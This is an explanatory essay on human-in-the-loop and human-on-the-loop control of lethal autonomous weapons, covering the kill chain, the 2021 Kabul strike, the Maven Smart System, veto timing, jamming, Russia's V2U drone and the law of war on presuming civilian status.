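# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of lethal autonomous weapons, and how well current systems tell targets apart

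## How a strike is decided

A lethal autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. US policy defines an "autonomous weapon system" in nearly the same words, though there are many competing definitions, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radars on its own. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition, which is a drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target. The V2U can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets without an operator.

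Much of the argument about lethal autonomous weapons concerns the engagement decision, the final decision to use force against a particular target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. In both cases, the engagement decision comes late in a longer process and depends on earlier work by other people and machines.

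The US military plans many strikes three or four days ahead. For targets that turn up unexpectedly, it uses a faster procedure, dynamic targeting, which sometimes has to finish in minutes. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the procedure into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain.

The US drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021 is unusually well documented because it went wrong. It hit a white Toyota Corolla during the evacuation of the city and killed ten civilians, three men and seven children, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). One of the men, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, investigated and blamed a series of errors, not criminal negligence.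 A human commander ordered the strike, so the case is not direct evidence about autonomous weapons, but it shows what each step requires of the person or machine that carries it out.

### From a sighting to a strike

Finding means detecting something that might be a target. Commanders decide beforehand which areas to watch and what to look for. In Kabul, Said told reporters, intelligence had linked a Corolla to particular locations, which made it "reasonable" to treat Ahmadi's car as a vehicle of interest, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. At this stage, *JP 3-60* (2018), the Department of Defense's joint targeting manual, allows staff to pursue a possible target, discard it, add it to a no-strike list, or keep looking if they do not yet know what it is.

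Software already does much of the work of finding targets. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to this kind of problem. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, is built largely on software from the company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public account of the system. Computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around each possible target, and human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels.

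The next step, the fix, establishes what the object is and where it is, precisely enough to hit it. Visual recognition, intercepted signals and electronic queries to friendly aircraft can all contribute. The U.S. Air Force separates three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, what it intends to do. For an enemy tank in open country, knowing the type may be nearly enough to decide whether to strike. But anyone could see that the Corolla was a car, so a program that correctly labelled it "car" would not have helped the strike team, who needed to know who was driving and why. Analysts saw the driver load heavy, jug-like objects and feared that they were explosives. The objects later appeared to have been water jugs, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone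 Strike*.

Tracking keeps the object in view during the rest of the process. If the sensors lose it, the team has to fix it again and perhaps even find it again. Software can take over part of this work too, sometimes inside the weapon. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a target that an operator had selected even after losing the data link. Tracking is also supposed to refine the identification, but in Kabul it reinforced a mistaken one. The team followed the Corolla for about eight hours, and nobody used that time to test the first guess. Analysts who already suspected the driver read his ordinary errands as further grounds for suspicion, which Said called confirmation bias.

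The decision to strike normally comes in the fourth step, which the military calls "target". Staff check the proposed target against the law of war, the list of prohibited targets and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own directives on when it may fight. They estimate the likely harm to civilians and nearby buildings, choose a weapon and seek approval. The Department of Defense lists the approval as a product of this step, before anyone transmits an order to fire. In Kabul, the decision belonged to the commander of the strike cell (the team running the operation), who was in the city.

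When a user selects a detected target in the Maven Smart System, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official used the system to turn an observed threat into a set of options for a commander. The ranking does not test whether the detected object should be struck, which is the judgment the Kabul team got wrong.

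Engaging means sending the order and firing. The operator has to receive and understand the order, and identification continues throughout in case something changes. In Kabul, a child was visible in the video two minutes before launch, but the operators did not notice, Stars and Stripes (2021) reported. In Said's view, the child was "100% not obvious" and a viewer would have had to be looking for one. A person could still have reversed the decision at any point before launch, but only if they had seen a reason to.

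Some weapons carry out much of this step alone. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. But the drones could adjust their course after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision, and detonate on impact. If the reports about the V2U are right, its software makes the engagement decision during the flight, and the last human decision is to launch.

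The last step is assessment, in which staff confirm that the weapon hit, estimate the damage and consider whether to attack again. A quick assessment can easily miss that the target was misidentified, because a destroyed car looks much the same on video whether or not it was the right one. The Kabul strike destroyed the car it was aimed at, but it was the wrong car. According to the German broadcaster DW, the Pentagon first described the target as a vehicle carrying suicide bombers towards the airport, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin later apologised for a "horrible mistake".

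These steps can overlap. An armed drone with good sensors may perform all six by itself, and software has shortened the sequence. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, US forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets, about ten times what had been possible before, according to CSIS. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day.

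These figures all measure speed and volume. CSIS holds that the system speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives no error rates to support that. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars into early US use of AI targeting in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased when the technology arrived and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The increase does not prove that AI was the cause, since the number and type of strikes can change at the same time, but it is a reason not to assume that faster targeting is also more careful.

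### Commander and operator

A strike usually involves both a commander and an operator, though discussions of "the human" tend to treat them as one person. The commander authorises the attack and sets limits on what the force may strike, where, when and at what risk to others. The operator runs the weapon. The two usually work in different places and look at different information, but in a small unit one person may do both jobs.

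Who holds the authority to engage depends on the mission. For a planned strike, the commander approves the target in advance and passes the authority to the aircrew, who must stay within their written instructions and the rules of engagement. For an unplanned strike, the crew may need clearance from someone else, such as a controller on the ground or aboard a surveillance aircraft. The commander can also delegate the authority with criteria the crew must meet before releasing a weapon. The U.S. Air Force recommends giving the authority to whichever command post has the best information, although certain sensitive targets need approval from a level above the joint force commander. The person who approved a target can therefore be a general who signed a list days earlier or a pilot with the target in view.

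*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives an example of this division in ground combat. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos had not pulled a trigger, but he immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

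With an autonomous weapon, some of the commander's limits are programmed as settings. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for weapons that complete their attacks within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, and that otherwise break off or ask the operator for input. The directive also obliges the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, and they keep that duty when software handles a step.

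### Two ways to be wrong

A strike team may attack something that is not a lawful target because a person or program wrongly classified it as one (a false positive), or fail to attack a lawful target because it went unrecognised (a miss). The Kabul strike was a false positive, and fear of a miss helped to cause it. A bombing had killed 13 US service members a few days earlier. The strike cell was following several vehicles and reported threats at once, and it had no intelligence from people on the ground.

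Reducing one of the two errors increases the other, because lawful and unlawful targets can look alike. Suppose that 1,000 cars approach a base, ten of them carry bombs, and a program gives each car a suspicion score from 0 to 100. If the guards fire on every car that scores above 50, they stop nine of the bombs but hit 40 harmless cars. If they raise the threshold to 80, they hit only four harmless cars, but four of the bombs get through. No threshold eliminates both errors, because a harmless car, such as one loaded with water jugs, can score higher than one carrying a bomb.

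Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. A second sensor, a closer look or another hour of watching may distinguish cars that the first score could not. But gathering evidence takes time, and the target may move out of reach or attack first. The U.S. Air Force therefore tells commanders to weigh the danger to civilians and friendly troops against the danger of attacking too late, and allows them to accept more risk when the threat is grave. How certain a commander must be before striking depends on how bad each error would be. A program's estimate of how likely a car is to carry a bomb does not settle how many innocent drivers a base may put at risk to stop one.

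Software that gathers data faster could give a commander more time to check it, but the commander could also use the time saved to strike sooner. In September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told US lawmakers that AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She questioned whether one person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time to stop it.

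### What the law asks

The law of war places three duties on those who plan and carry out an attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack that they expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

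None of these duties requires certainty, which nobody has in war. This raises the questions of how sure a commander must be before an attack and whether target-recognition software can make anyone that sure. It is also unclear when a person must make the engagement decision, given that people have made it badly even with hours of video and every source in agreement, and why some defences already fire without waiting for a person to decide. Ramos, who opposes handing the decision to machines in close ground combat, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse with a target. US policy exempts some supervised autonomous weapons from the special senior approval that others need, if they protect bases, ships and vehicles by intercepting sudden or massed attacks and select only equipment, such as incoming missiles, and not people.

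## In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

The word "loop" comes from control engineering, where it means a repeating cycle of measuring, deciding and acting. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again, all without human help. In 1965 M. J. Pedelty, who was reviewing artificial intelligence for NASA, sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without (DiNapoli, *The End of the Loop*, 2026), and the term "on the loop" came later.

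Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, applied the three terms to weapons in definitions that DiNapoli still cites. A weapon with a human in the loop needs a human command, and one with a human on the loop has an operator who can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop operates without any human input or interaction. No existing weapon fits this last definition literally, because someone has to program it, deploy it and switch it on. The useful question is the narrower one of whether a person has any say in the engagement decision while there is still time for it to make a difference.

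### The official categories

The U.S. Department of Defense, in Directive 3000.09, divides weapons in nearly the same places under different names. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs the two vocabularies like this:

| Arrangement | Category in Directive 3000.09 | Who selects the particular target | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | The operator | Withhold the selection, so that nothing happens |
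| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watch and halt the attack |
| Human out of the loop | Autonomous | The weapon | Nothing in time |

The pairs do not match exactly, because the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" includes supervised weapons. A ship's gun that selects and fires on incoming missiles by itself is an autonomous weapon even if a sailor supervises it and can switch it off. Someone who knows only that a weapon is "autonomous" in the American sense therefore cannot tell whether anyone can stop it.

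"Semi-autonomous" also covers more than "in the loop" suggests. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and steer the weapon in. The operator only has to select individual targets or a "specific target group". Most people probably picture a human in the loop as a remote crew choosing a target and giving the command, much like the armed drones of the day that Human Rights Watch (2013) gave as its example when comparing the two vocabularies.

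Missiles that lock on after launch fit the category least well. Suppose a crew fires one at a warship five minutes' flight away. The seeker, the sensor in the missile's nose, switches on only near the end of the flight and homes in on a ship it finds there. In five minutes a ship doing 30 knots moves more than four kilometres, and a ferry may have come into the area. The Department still counts the missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only what they selected. A person is in the loop here because the crew predicts what the seeker will find, and that prediction can be wrong.

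### Consent and veto

A weapon with a human in the loop holds fire until a person approves the shot, while one with a human on the loop fires unless a person vetoes it. Engineers call these management by consent and management by exception. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at MIT, applies the distinction to the Patriot, an American air defence missile. In semi-automatic mode the system queries the crew and waits for an answer, and in automatic mode it engages without waiting.

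Operators may fail to respond because they are looking at another screen, they do not believe the alarm, the radio link has failed, or they are dead. If the weapon needs their consent to fire, their silence can result in a miss. If they have only a veto, it can result in a false positive. Suppose the guards' program flags 49 of 1,000 approaching cars, nine of them carrying bombs and 40 harmless, and the guards have no time to look at ten of the 49. If their gun needs consent, those ten cars drive on, and about two of them carry bombs. If the guards have only a veto, the gun fires on all ten, and about eight are harmless.

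Speed is the usual argument for the veto. DiNapoli reports that in February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North American airspace, told senators that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that decisions could come "at the speed of relevance".

The roboticist Noel Sharkey splits the range more finely. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, sets out five levels:

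1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Levels 1 to 3 all count as in the loop, so the phrase covers both a commander who spends a day on one target and an operator who clicks "approve" on a target that a program picked a moment ago. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), rejects levels 3 and 4. It rejects level 3 because of automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine's recommendation, and level 4 because a short time to veto makes that bias worse and leaves no room for doubt.

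### When a veto is real

How short is too short is partly a matter of arithmetic. To stop a wrong attack, a person has to notice that the weapon has chosen a target, understand that the choice is wrong, and get a stop order to the weapon. Write *n*, *u* and *a* for the seconds that noticing, understanding and acting take. Write *w* for the seconds between the moment the choice appears on the screen and the last moment at which a stop order still works. The veto is real only if

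*n* + *u* + *a* < *w*.

*w* lasts almost until impact for a drone that can break off its dive, but only until firing for a gun, because nobody can recall a shell.

If a drone picks out a vehicle from one kilometre away and flies at it at 40 metres per second, the operator supervising it has 25 seconds to stop the attack. The distance is realistic, since a Ukrainian drone user quoted in Martyshchenko's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* ("Found it, hit it, now without an operator") described software that detects a target from a kilometre away. If the operator takes three seconds to notice the box around the vehicle, ten to recognise an ambulance and two to send the stop order, the drone turns away after 15 seconds, ten seconds before impact.

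Ten seconds for understanding is optimistic. Bertuccelli estimated that a Patriot officer takes 10 to 60 seconds to verify a launch and identify the target. Reading a radar display is a different task from recognising a vehicle on video, so this range is only a rough guide. If understanding takes 20 seconds, the stop order arrives as the drone hits. If it takes 60 seconds, the software would have to show its choice while the drone was still 2.6 kilometres away.

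The clock may also start before the operator can see the target. The same Ukrainian user said that the software sometimes detects a target when the person cannot see it at all. If our operator can make out the vehicle only from 400 metres, ten seconds remain, but recognising it and sending the order take 12.

Suppose the operator now has four drones, and all four choose a target at the same moment. The operator deals with the first in 15 seconds, turns to the second, and finishes examining its target at 25 seconds, just as the other three drones hit. The operator nominally supervises four weapons but in this case had a real veto over only one.

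Some weapons already in service leave the operator far less time. The C-RAM is an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Human Rights Watch quotes two accounts of its operator's role. A US Army publication said a human operator certifies the target, which suggests that the gun needs consent to fire, while Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, said the operator has half a second to veto. If Singer's timing is right, the difference between consent and veto hardly matters, because the operator has time to react but not to investigate. The German Mantis, built to protect bases in Afghanistan, could fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a projectile about three kilometres away. Human Rights Watch found its sources unclear on whether the person monitoring the Mantis could override it.

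For this reason Human Rights Watch also calls weapons "fully autonomous" if a human is on the loop but supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of it. That seems right in substance, though it makes the category depend on the situation. The same operator supervising the same drone can be on the loop over an empty steppe and out of it over a town, where there is more to look at and less time to identify it.

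The Department of Defense's definition of a supervised weapon requires a design that lets operators intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is different from a veto over each attack. Suppose a gun that fires at a new target every ten seconds starts mistaking friendly drones for hostile ones. An operator who needs 15 seconds to realise this and two more to switch the gun off loses two friendly drones and saves the rest. Whether that meets the definition depends on whether two drones are an acceptable loss. An operator can thus have effective control over a series of shots but none over any single shot, which is much less reassuring if the targets are people.

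Giving operators enough time to intervene is also not sufficient. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) discusses a weapon that goes beyond the targets its operator first intended while fighting an enemy whose own autonomous weapon will not stop. An operator who halts the weapon may lose the fight. The paper concludes that operators need guidelines on when to override, as well as a way to stop the weapon.

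### What a weapon can do and how people use it

South Korea installed the SGR-1, a stationary sentry robot with a machine gun, along its border with North Korea for testing in 2010. It detected people by heat and motion and alerted soldiers at a command centre, who decided whether to fire. According to Human Rights Watch, the robot could not fire without a human command, but the journal of an engineering institute reported that it also had an automatic mode in which it could make the decision itself. These accounts are compatible because the first describes how soldiers used the robot and the second describes what it was able to do.

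The same gap appears in a newer weapon, the Altius drone made by the American company Anduril. Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks in groups, and according to Just Security they could plausibly count as autonomous. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that once the drone has identified a possible target, the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. If units use it that way, they are choosing to keep a person in the loop, although the drone does not need one.

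A choice of this kind is easy to reverse. A drone without recognition software needs its operator, but if the software is already aboard and only an order or a setting restricts its use, a commander who is losing operators or radio links could lift that restriction overnight. The Department of Defense takes account of this in its 2023 directive, which requires senior review of a weapon with an autonomous mode even if it also has a semi-autonomous one, unless it falls under an exemption such as the one for supervised defences. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, gives the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system as examples of weapons whose modes differ in autonomy. The Department also requires commanders to use a weapon in line with its approval, so a unit may not use a weapon autonomously if it was approved as semi-autonomous.

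Outsiders rarely know which mode of control a force used. In 2021 a report to the UN Security Council described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya's second civil war, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone. According to Just Security, Libyan government forces used the drone to identify and attack supply convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection between the operator and the munition. Some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 was fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is supposed to carry out its precision strikes from start to finish.

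Only a record of who marked each target, and when, would establish whether a person or the drone selected the targets in Libya. STM's account of what the drone is for does not establish this, since buyers can use a weapon in ways the maker did not intend. The missing data connection does not either, because an operator could have selected a truck on the screen before the link was lost, or somebody could have launched the drone towards a road and left it to select a truck itself. The evidence that this was the first time an autonomous weapon hunted people is weaker than many accounts suggest.

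### A group of targets or a kind of target

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would like the Pentagon to stop using the loop terms altogether. One of his objections is that a human's position in or out of the loop depends on how the loop is defined, and anyone can redefine it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is defined as driving the car, but on the loop if it is defined as keeping a distance from the car ahead. He sees the same problem with the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to accompany its fighters. The fighter pilot would "call plays", in the words of a former Air Force secretary, and the uncrewed aircraft would carry them out, which leaves it unclear whether the pilot is in the loop or on it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

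Defining the loop by the engagement decision removes most of this freedom. If the pilot orders an attack on the radar on a certain hill, the pilot has selected the target and is in the loop, however much flying the other aircraft does. If the order is to clear the valley of air defences, the other aircraft selects the targets. This definition does not answer another of DiNapoli's objections, that "in the loop" sets no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement, so a careless click counts as much as a day's deliberation.

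The directive has always allowed an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to select a "specific target group", but it did not define the phrase until 2023. Scharre writes that the lack of a definition caused considerable confusion. The 2023 text defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft. A general class of targets or a specific model of tank does not qualify. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the new directive because it determines how much a weapon can do by itself and still count as semi-autonomous.

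The Harpy, an Israeli drone used against enemy radars since the early 1990s, falls on the autonomous side of that line. Its users choose the area, the time and the kind of target, but not the individual radar. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Since the 2023 clarification, it is hard to see how it could not be, because "enemy radars" is a general class.

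Yet Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012, some twenty years after the Harpy appeared, that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. This is partly because some people expect an autonomous weapon to be clever. Human Rights Watch borrowed Sharkey's distinction between automatic machines, which follow a programmed sequence in a structured setting, and autonomous ones, which operate in open and unstructured surroundings, and classed missile defences as automatic. The American definition does not use this distinction. The Congressional Research Service points out that it rests mainly on the operator's role and not on how sophisticated the technology is. Under that definition, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on whether it selects its own targets, however simple or sophisticated it is.

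A target group can also break up after the operator has selected it. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation looks like a specific target group at launch, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. This raises the question of whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks.

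At 30 kilometres an hour a tank covers ten kilometres in 20 minutes, so the formation's tanks could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. That circle may also contain other tanks, including captured, abandoned or friendly ones. If the drones attack any tank they find there, they are targeting a general class, and a semi-autonomous operation has become autonomous without anyone changing a setting. If a sensor has followed each tank since the formation broke up, the operator's selection arguably still holds. If not, the cautious course is for the drones to seek new operator input or abandon the attack. The directive already requires this of a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its users intended, but the scattered tanks may still be within both limits. Just Security regards the question as open, as well as how far the commander who approved the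 original attack would be responsible for an unlawful one.

### How jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

Asking the operator again requires a working radio link, which drones in Ukraine often lack. An attack drone normally sends video to its operator and receives steering commands. A jammer drowns these signals in noise. The link tends to be worst just before the hit, when the drone is low, far from its operator and close to any jammers protecting the target.

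An operator can consent to an attack by marking the target before the link is lost, and that consent remains in force afterward. Nobody can veto an attack in advance, however, because a veto responds to what the weapon does next. A drone that flies on without a link therefore either attacks a target that a person has already selected or selects one itself, with the human out of the loop. Jamming makes on-the-loop control impossible, so whoever builds the drone has to choose between in-the-loop and out-of-the-loop control.

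Most of the well-documented drones attack a target that an operator has already selected. Their software takes over only for terminal guidance, the last stretch of the flight, as in early versions of the American Switchblade 600. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how this works with the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition. A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects a target, and the station sends the target's coordinates and pictures to the Lancet. In the final approach the operator can switch on an AI function, which one operator called "Ira", and it "takes over and does the job", even against moving armoured vehicles. The Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone that went into serial production in May 2025, seems to work the same way. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution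 Is Not Here Yet* reports that, according to the Tyuvik's developers, the drone strikes autonomously after operators have determined the target.

Makers have an incentive to exaggerate even this much. ZALA Aero, which builds the Lancet, has credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person steering to the end, so such strikes may not be proof of capable onboard guidance.

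During terminal guidance, nobody can call off the strike. At 40 metres per second, a drone covers the last 500 metres in about 12 seconds. A child can walk into view in that time, as one did before the Kabul strike, and the drone will not turn away unless its software recognises the child and is programmed to respond by aborting. But this period is short, and the target is still the one a person chose.

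Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields, gave software somewhat more of the targeting decision, because the drones could set priorities among the targets in a group that an operator had selected. Parked aircraft fit the directive's definition of a specific target group far better than moving tanks do, because they form a discrete group, stay where they are, and had little else of the same shape nearby to be confused with. If software chose between one bomber and the next, it did so within limits that people had set, so calling the operation semi-autonomous is reasonable. That label would not be reasonable if the same software were used on a column of trucks along a public road.

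### Russia's V2U

The V2U is the strongest candidate in this war for a drone that picks its own targets from the start. Ukraine's military intelligence first saw it at a military festival in Kazan in September 2024, and its first known use in combat came five months later in the Sumy region, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The intelligence service described its key feature as the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets", according to Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). Kohanets's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* explains that the drone navigates by comparing what its camera sees with stored photographs of the terrain. Jammers cannot interrupt that process.

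Russia has used the V2U drone as more than an experiment. Serhii Flash, who reports on drones on Telegram, wrote in May 2025 that V2Us were active in three areas of the front and flew 30 to 50 sorties a day, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. CSIS says the drones operate in groups and recognise one another by painted markings, and that Russia has kept developing them despite civilian casualties.

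Examining a captured drone normally shows what it can do, but not how its crew used it or whether an operator was involved in an attack. A drone with no radio is an exception, because nobody can approve or stop an attack by a drone that cannot receive messages. Ukrainian analysts found no communication parts for operator control in the V2Us they examined, but they did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. Based on these findings and the drones' observed behaviour, CSIS concluded that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

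However, *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, a Ukrainian news report based on information from the same intelligence service, lists a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator and describes an option to fly the drone by live video over the phone network. Russia may have built several versions, or removed the modem from later ones. A V2U with a working modem could have a person in the loop on one flight and none on the next, depending on phone coverage and the crew's choice. Nearly all of the evidence also comes from one side in the war, and Long War Journal hedges its account with "if these reports are true". CSIS's "likely" seems about right for the drones without a link, but it would be too strong for every V2U that has flown.

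### What the Ukrainian evidence covers

By October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) calls an autonomous drone. That label does not make clear whether the drone selects targets or only follows the ones its pilots mark. NPR also reports a warning by President Volodymyr Zelenskyy that AI might take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027, which implies that he thought it had not yet done so. A month earlier, *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026) ("Without GPS or a constant link"), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, described AI that helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet replace the operator completely.

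Reliable figures on how often these drones hit are much scarcer than descriptions of how they work. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose companies make the Lupynis drone and other AI-guided weapons, told NPR that the technology "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but he sells the drones and the number has no stated baseline. Flash's figure of 30 to 50 sorties a day is for launches, not hits.

Even a reliable hit rate would not show whether the targets were lawful. Suppose that 70 of every 100 drones strike the object they were heading for. If operators marked all 100 objects, the hit rate measures guidance, and the person who marked a wrong target is responsible for it. If the drones chose their own targets and ten of the 70 objects they hit were civilian cars, the hit rate is still 70 per cent. Judging a drone like the V2U would also require knowing what share of its chosen targets were lawful,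 which neither army has much reason to publish.

Letting software select targets also gives the other side something new to attack. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("The development can no longer be stopped"), published in October 2026, the Ukrainian commentator Maksym Savanevskyi discussed why jamming may be losing its effect on AI-guided drones and what dummy targets can do against them. A jammer cuts the link between a drone and its operator, so it is no use against a drone that does not need an operator. A dummy target such as a plywood tank can deceive both human operators and targeting software.

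## How sure a commander must be of a target

A drone that misidentifies its target may waste its warhead on a plywood tank, or it may mistake a bus for a troop carrier and kill people whom the law of war protects. The law sets out how carefully an attacker must check a target before firing and what to do if doubt remains.

### The treaty and the states outside it

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Five of its articles deal with identifying targets:

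- Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction.
- Article 50 covers doubt about people. If an attacker doubts whether someone is a civilian, that person counts as a civilian.
- Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and forbids indiscriminate attacks.
- Article 52 defines a military objective. Its nature, location, purpose or use must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite advantage in the circumstances of the moment. If an attacker doubts whether the enemy is using a house, school or place of worship, the attacker must presume that it is not.
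- Article 57 sets out the duty of precaution, under which attackers must do "everything feasible to verify" the target.

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Several of these states matter for autonomous weapons. Israel makes the Harpy, Turkey makes the Kargu-2, and the United States struck thousands of targets in Iran in 2026, when neither country was a party to the Protocol.

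States outside the treaty must still follow customary law, the rules that develop from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. The duty to distinguish is customary, and the United States accepts it. It is less clear whether the rule on doubt is also customary. For objects, the United States has largely accepted that it is. In 1997 the US government told the Senate that the rule was already custom, and in 1999 the country joined a protocol on landmines that contains the same wording. For people, the American legal scholar Michael Schmitt argues that the rule is customary in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023), citing a 2004 judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, two law professors at West Point, call the matter unsettled in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023),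 partly because states rarely disclose how they choose targets or why.

### The American reversal of 2023

In the first edition of its *Law of War Manual* (2015), the Department of Defense took the view that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The manual forbade attacks on purely speculative grounds but otherwise let commanders act on what they knew, even in doubtful cases. It argued that a presumption of civilian status would demand more certainty than war allows and would reward enemies who hide among civilians.

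The Department reversed this position on July 31, 2023. Under the revised text, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, the Department's general counsel at the time, called this presumption a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. The revision also added a section on how to verify targets.

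The change is limited, because the revised manual still allows a commander to attack despite some doubt after taking feasible steps to verify the target and acting in good faith. But the commander can't treat a lack of information as permission, and must treat a man on a road as a civilian if nothing is known about him. Software can follow this rule only if it can label a person "unknown" and that label makes the weapon hold fire. A program that must choose between "fighter" and "civilian" based on the higher score would mark a man for attack if his "fighter" score were 51 per cent.

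Nasu and Watts object that the revised presumption is broader than the Protocol's. The treaty rule applies only in cases of doubt, while the manual seems to tell soldiers to start by assuming that everything around them is civilian. Nasu and Watts also read "considered", the word used in Article 50, as less formal than "presumed", the word used in Article 52. This second argument looks weak. The drafters replaced "presumed" with "considered" to avoid a clash with a separate presumption about prisoners of war. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, quote a commentary by participants in the negotiations, which states that the change did not alter the meaning.

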